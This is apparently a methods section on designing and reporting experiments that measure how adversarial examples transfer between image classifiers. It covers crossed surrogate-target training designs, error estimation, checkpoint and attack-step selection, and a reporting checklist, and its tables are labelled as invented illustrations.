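A threat estimate starts with a description of what the attacker has. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can query the target, how much of its output they see, and the quantity and quality of their data. These facts determine which surrogates the attacker could train and tune, and how. The target keeps its owner's settings, which the attacker usually doesn't know. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial image-recognition services using 180 combinations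 of surrogate, training data and attack. No surrogate architecture was best overall, so a study with one default surrogate could easily have missed the most dangerous one.

A claim about networks in general has to hold over a range of reasonable settings, not just at one default. The experimenter should define that range before training anything, for example as all learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 that give at least 88% clean accuracy.

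### Crossing the settings of the two networks

Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how the learning rate affects transfer between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The experimenter trains five surrogates at each of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), each with its own random initial weights and batch order, and trains fifteen separate targets the same way. Attacking every target from every surrogate gives 225 pairs. The table shows invented transfer success rates, averaged over the 25 pairs in each cell.

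| Surrogate's learning rate | Target at 0.1 | Target at 0.01 | Target at 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 49% | 31% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 54% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 44% | 35% | 26% | 35% |
| Average | 55% | 46% | 28% | 43% |

The right-hand column gives the surrogate effect. The attacker loses 14 points on average when the surrogate's rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The bottom row gives the target effect, which is 27 points over the same range. The three cells in which both networks have the same rate average 49% and the other six average 40%, so the matching effect is 9 points. Each surrogate rate and each target rate makes up a third of both groups, so a good surrogate rate or a vulnerable target rate can't favour either group.

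Smaller designs mix these effects together. The next table uses the same invented numbers.

| Design | Change in success rate | Apparent effect | What it combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the surrogate at 0.1, lower the target's rate | 67% to 31% | 36 points | Target (27) and matching (9) |
| Keep the target at 0.1, lower the surrogate's rate | 67% to 44% | 23 points | Surrogate (14) and matching (9) |
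| Lower both rates together | 67% to 26% | 41 points | Surrogate (14) and target (27) |

Zimmer and Karame's experiment with fixed surrogates uses the first of these designs. In the invented results, this design would lead a researcher to attribute 36 points of protection to the target's lower rate, although 9 of those points come from the mismatch with the surrogates.

Finding the best surrogate against one target doesn't reliably reveal a matching effect. In the invented results, surrogates trained at 0.1 are the best choice even against targets trained at 0.001, by 31% to 26%, because the 9-point matching bonus doesn't make up for the 14 points lost by using a poor surrogate rate. The test can also suggest a matching effect where there is none. The weight-decay experiment by Gubri and colleagues filled in only one column of such a table. A second column, with targets trained at another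 weight decay, would show whether the best surrogate value changes with the target's.

Real results won't follow such a simple pattern. Adversarial examples might transfer better between models trained with similar learning rates, for instance, so the paper should print the whole table as well as the three effects. Percentages also become compressed near 0% and 100%. Suppose a better surrogate and a weaker target each multiply the odds of success by nine. Starting from 50%, either change alone gives 90%, but both together give only 98.8%. Each change alone adds 40 points, but together they add only 49, so the settings appear to interact when the results only reflect the upper limit. Repeating the analysis with log odds guards against this mistake.

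In the table, the learning rate is a single setting for the whole run. To find out when during training it has its effect, an experiment has to switch rates partway through, as in the design proposed earlier for early alignment.

### Why 225 pairs are not 225 observations

An obvious error margin comes from the number of images. With 1,000 images and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

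Measuring how much the result varies across images with the same two networks doesn't show how much it would change if the experimenter retrained those networks from different initial weights.

Variation between training runs can easily be larger. For instance, the four results for Zimmer and Karame's default target under the query attack had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, although the attack's random choices probably contributed. Suppose that retraining a surrogate changes its transfer success rate with a standard deviation of 4 points. Testing one surrogate on 1,000 images, which has a sampling error of 1.6 points, then gives a combined standard error of √(1.6² + 4²), or 4.3 points. Using 10,000 images reduces this only to 4.0, whereas averaging over five surrogates tested on the same 1,000 images reduces it to 2.4.

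Gubri and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 surrogate three times, with a new sample of images each time, and reported an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the average. This interval includes variation from training the attacker's surrogate but not from training the owner's target, because the ten targets stayed the same. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With five runs it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is the reason for using five seeds here.

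The 225 pairs come from only 30 networks, and each surrogate takes part in 15 of them. If one surrogate happens to be 5 points better than the others trained at its rate, all 15 of its results rise together. A simple model makes this explicit:

success rate of a pair = cell average + surrogate's luck + target's luck + remainder

Suppose the last three terms have standard deviations of 4, 3 and 2 points. The table compares the correct standard errors with those calculated as if the pairs were independent. Neither includes variation from the choice of images.

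| Quantity | Pairs treated as independent | Shared networks taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Average of one cell | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Surrogate effect, 0.1 against 0.001 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Matching effect | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The error in the surrogate effect depends mainly on the number of surrogates at each learning rate, which is five here, so adding targets hardly reduces it. For the matching effect, chance differences between models cancel because every surrogate and every target counts equally towards the matched and unmatched groups. This makes the crossed design especially good at detecting a matching effect. The cancellation is exact only if a surrogate that happens to transfer well has the same advantage against targets of every learning rate, so the real error in the matching effect will probably be larger than 0.3 points.

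With real data, the experimenter can estimate these errors by resampling networks instead of pairs. The experimenter draws five surrogates with replacement at each rate, does the same for the targets, recalculates the effects, and repeats this a few thousand times. With five networks per group, the estimated error for the surrogate effect is about a tenth too small, compared with almost two-thirds too small when the pairs are treated as independent.

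### What does equal training mean?

Two networks with different settings can't have the same training in every respect, so the experimenter has to choose what to hold equal. That choice determines what the experiment measures.

| Held equal | What can still differ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Updates, training loss, clean accuracy | What happens if someone changes this setting and leaves the rest of the recipe alone? |
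| Updates | Number of times each image appears in training | Does the setting matter apart from the number of steps? |
| Training loss | Epochs, updates, clean accuracy | Do networks that fit their training data equally well differ in transfer? |
| Clean accuracy | Epochs, updates, training loss | Do equally good classifiers differ in transfer? |

In the learning-rate example, the batch size is constant, so equal epochs also mean equal updates. The experiment can either train all the models for the same time or train each one until it reaches the same result.

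Comparing networks at equal clean accuracy can introduce a new confound. Suppose a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 90% accuracy at epoch 12, and one trained at 0.001 reaches it at epoch 140. The first checkpoint is near the start of its run and the second is near the end, and a surrogate's position in its run can change transfer by more than ten points. Matching accuracy can also hide part of the effect under study. If a low learning rate reduces transfer because it produces a worse classifier, comparing only equally accurate classifiers will remove that difference.

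An owner who wants to know whether lowering the learning rate will protect a target model needs to compare models trained for the same number of epochs. Someone who wants to know whether the learning rate changes what a network learns, rather than how well it learns, needs to compare networks at equal accuracy or equal loss. An experimenter who has the checkpoints can report both comparisons with little extra work, as long as they name the main one in advance.

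### Choosing a checkpoint

Experimenters should plot transfer success across checkpoints for each surrogate run. With a result from only one epoch, they can't tell whether a surrogate transfers worse throughout training or just peaks at a different time. If the learning rate drops in steps, they should save most of the checkpoints just after each drop, because transfer success on CIFAR-10 peaked within about five epochs of a drop.

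A threat estimate also needs a rule for choosing one checkpoint. At every epoch, Gubri and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples from images not used in the final test and tried them on a separate set of validation targets. The CIFAR-10 validation targets included VGG11, MLPMixer and another independently trained ResNet-50, while the final targets included VGG13, ConvMixer and a different ResNet-50. The rule selected epoch 54 of 150 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 of 90 on ImageNet.

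An attacker could follow this procedure without using the real target. But validation targets that differ only in architecture don't test whether the chosen epoch suits a target trained with other settings. In the crossed design, the validation targets should therefore cover all three learning rates. Choosing one epoch for all five surrogates at a given rate is also better than choosing one for each, since separate choices would partly reflect random variation between runs.

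### Choosing an attack step

The attack raises the same problem, because it too is an optimisation that can run for too long. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, found that the momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step. To compare attacks at their best, they ran each for 100 steps and selected a step for each image i by a leave-one-out rule:

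tᵢ* = the step t with the highest value of (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1[C(xⱼᵗ) ≠ yⱼ]

Here N is the number of images, xⱼᵗ is image j after t steps, yⱼ is its correct class and C is the target's prediction. The term in square brackets is 1 if the target is wrong and 0 if it is right. For image i, the rule uses the step that fools the target on the largest share of the other images.

Leaving out one image makes almost no difference when N is large. If step 8 fools the target on 612 of 1,000 images and no other step fools it on more than 600, removing one image can't change which step is best. The rule therefore picks step 8 for every image, and the reported success rate is the peak of the curve, 61.2%. This evaluates each attack at its own best step, which is a sensible way to compare attacks. But the rule relies on the target's outputs, so it overstates what an attacker without access to the target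 could achieve. For a threat estimate, the experimenter should choose both the step and the checkpoint on the validation targets.

Transfer success is worth plotting against the number of attack steps, because any fixed number favours some attacks over others. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks and recommends such a plot for each. Momentum-type attacks levelled off within ten steps and sometimes became worse after that, while many other attacks needed more steps.

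The number of image copies that an attack processes at each step also affects its success rate. When transferring from an Inception v3 surrogate to a ResNet-50 target, VT with 20 copies per step succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy. DI with 20 copies succeeded 76.5% of the time.

The measured effect of training settings can depend on the number of attack steps. Suppose surrogate A's success rate peaks at 60% at step 8 and surrogate B's peaks at 62% at step 30, but at step 10 the rates are 59% and 50%. A would then appear 9 points better in a ten-step comparison, although B is 2 points better when each is measured at its peak.

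Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks at equal running time. In their targeted attacks on DenseNet201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both ran for the same time. A longer run raised MIDI-FGSM's success rate from below 20% at the usual 40 steps to almost 80%.

They also warn against stopping when the attack succeeds on the surrogate, because that happened almost immediately, long before transfer levelled off. The surrogate's loss was no better a guide, because against an adversarially trained target, transfer peaked after about ten steps while the loss kept rising to the end.

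Giving attacks equal time makes sense for estimating a threat, though running time depends on the hardware and on how efficient the code is. The total should also include the time spent training the surrogate, since a method such as SAM doubles it. Equal time matters less in a study of what networks have in common, because the experimenter uses one simple attack throughout.

### Images, perturbation limits and targets

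Wang and colleagues used four controls in their July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities to distinguish shared adversarial directions from general damage to the image. They set a small perturbation limit, ran targeted tests, paired ordinary networks with robust ones of the same architecture, and counted only images that every system classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the average success rates of two attacks that were created on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three ordinary networks with other architectures.

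| Test | Simple iterated attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

At 4/255, the untargeted OPS attack still succeeded against the surrogate on 96.4% of images, so the drop comes from poorer transfer. The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect. At 16/255, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B raised the simple attack's average on the same three targets from 6.2% to 78.3%.

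The robustness-mismatch test is an extreme case of the matching problem. The simple attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images when it used that network to make the adversarial examples, but on only 0.4% when it used an ordinary ResNet-50. Two networks with the same architecture can share almost no adversarial examples, so matching architectures isn't necessarily enough to match the networks.

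A small perturbation limit is a good default, but it can leave too little transfer to study. If the success rate is 2.8%, a training setting that halves it lowers it by only 1.4 points, and with 500 images the standard error is 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, success rates at 4/255 are often above 50%, so this isn't a problem there. On ImageNet, the experimenter may need more images or an additional test at 8/255.

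The more networks an experiment includes, the fewer images they all classify correctly. If 30 networks each had 90% clean accuracy and made independent errors, only about 4% of images would remain. In practice, errors overlap a great deal, so the real share will be much higher, but the remaining images will be the easier ones. A useful check is to repeat the count for each pair of networks, using all images that both classify correctly.

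The experimenter should also attack each target directly and report transfer as a share of the direct success rate. Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B to attack two other adversarially trained networks, and fooled a ViT-B on 7.4% of images and a ResNet-50 on 6.8%. The same attack made directly on these networks succeeded on 42.0% and 32.2% of images. Transfer was 18% of the direct success rate for the ViT-B and 21% for the ResNet-50, which reverses their order. This correction changes nothing if direct attacks succeed on every image, as they often do with ordinary networks. The experimenter should then use a smaller perturbation limit, at which some direct attacks fail.

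The choice of targets can also change the conclusion. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks (whose neurons send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which adapt their computation to each image). Earlier comparisons had relied mainly on convolutional networks. When convolutional networks were the surrogates, the attack by Wang, Ren and colleagues beat the momentum attack on convolutional networks and transformers but lost to it on spiking and dynamic networks. At best, the same adversarial example fooled all 18 models for 5.56% of images.

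Most of these models also differ in training. For example, some of the transformers learned from another network's outputs, and the spiking networks were converted from convolutional ones. The comparison shows that rankings depend on the choice of targets, but not whether architecture alone causes the differences.

Yu and colleagues also measure transfer in a way that can change how attacks rank. They divide the number of images that fool both networks by the number that fool the surrogate. For transfer from a ResNet-50 to a VGG16, this gives 66.3% for the attack by Wang, Ren and colleagues and 62.0% for the momentum attack. But the attack by Wang, Ren and colleagues fooled the surrogate on only 92.8% of images, while the momentum attack fooled it on almost all of them. As a share of all 5,000 images, the results are 61.6% and 61.9%, so the momentum attack is very slightly ahead.

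### What a smaller experiment can still show

The full learning-rate design requires 30 training runs of 150 epochs each, or 4,500 epochs in total. The attacks take much less computation. A 50-step attack on 1,000 images takes 50,000 gradient computations, about as many as one epoch on CIFAR-10, and the experimenter can test the resulting images on all 15 targets. Measuring transfer curves by attacking from 15 checkpoints of each surrogate would add 225 epochs' worth of computation, or 5%.

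If surrogate and target have the same architecture, each network can serve in both roles as long as it doesn't attack itself. Fifteen networks give 210 pairs with half the training. A reasonable minimum is two learning rates with three networks at each, or six runs totaling 900 epochs. This is still enough to estimate a surrogate effect, a target effect and a matching effect. The two rates should be at the ends of the stated range, since Zimmer and Karame saw almost no change in robust accuracy between 0.1 and 0.01 but a large change by 0.001.

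Such a small experiment can detect only large effects. With the standard deviation of 4 points assumed above, the surrogate effect would have a standard error of at least 3.3 points, so a difference below about 7 points could be due to chance. Testing only two rates would also miss any peak between them.

Testing every combination of settings becomes impractical when several settings vary. With three values for each of six settings, the surrogate and target each have 729 possible configurations, which makes more than 530,000 combinations before any repeat runs. Drawing each network's settings at random from the stated range is better for a claim about networks in general. Twenty such networks give 380 ordered pairs, which is enough to estimate roughly how much transfer varies over the range, but not to separate the effects of six settings.

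On ImageNet, even six training runs may require too much compute. The experimenter can then compare several published sets of weights for the same architecture and restrict the claim to those training recipes.

### Reporting checklist

- The claim, with either the attacker's resources or the range of settings it covers.
- Every training setting of both networks, or the exact name of any downloaded weights.
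- The number of separately trained surrogates and targets, and the variation between runs.
- The quantity held equal across settings: epochs, updates, training loss or clean accuracy.
- The full table of surrogate settings against target settings, including mismatched pairs.
- Transfer curves over checkpoints, with the images and validation targets used to choose one.
- Transfer curves over attack steps, with the running time and the number of image copies per step.
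- The perturbation limits, the results of any targeted tests, and the success rate of a direct attack on each target.
- The clean accuracy of every network, the images counted, and the number left after any selection.
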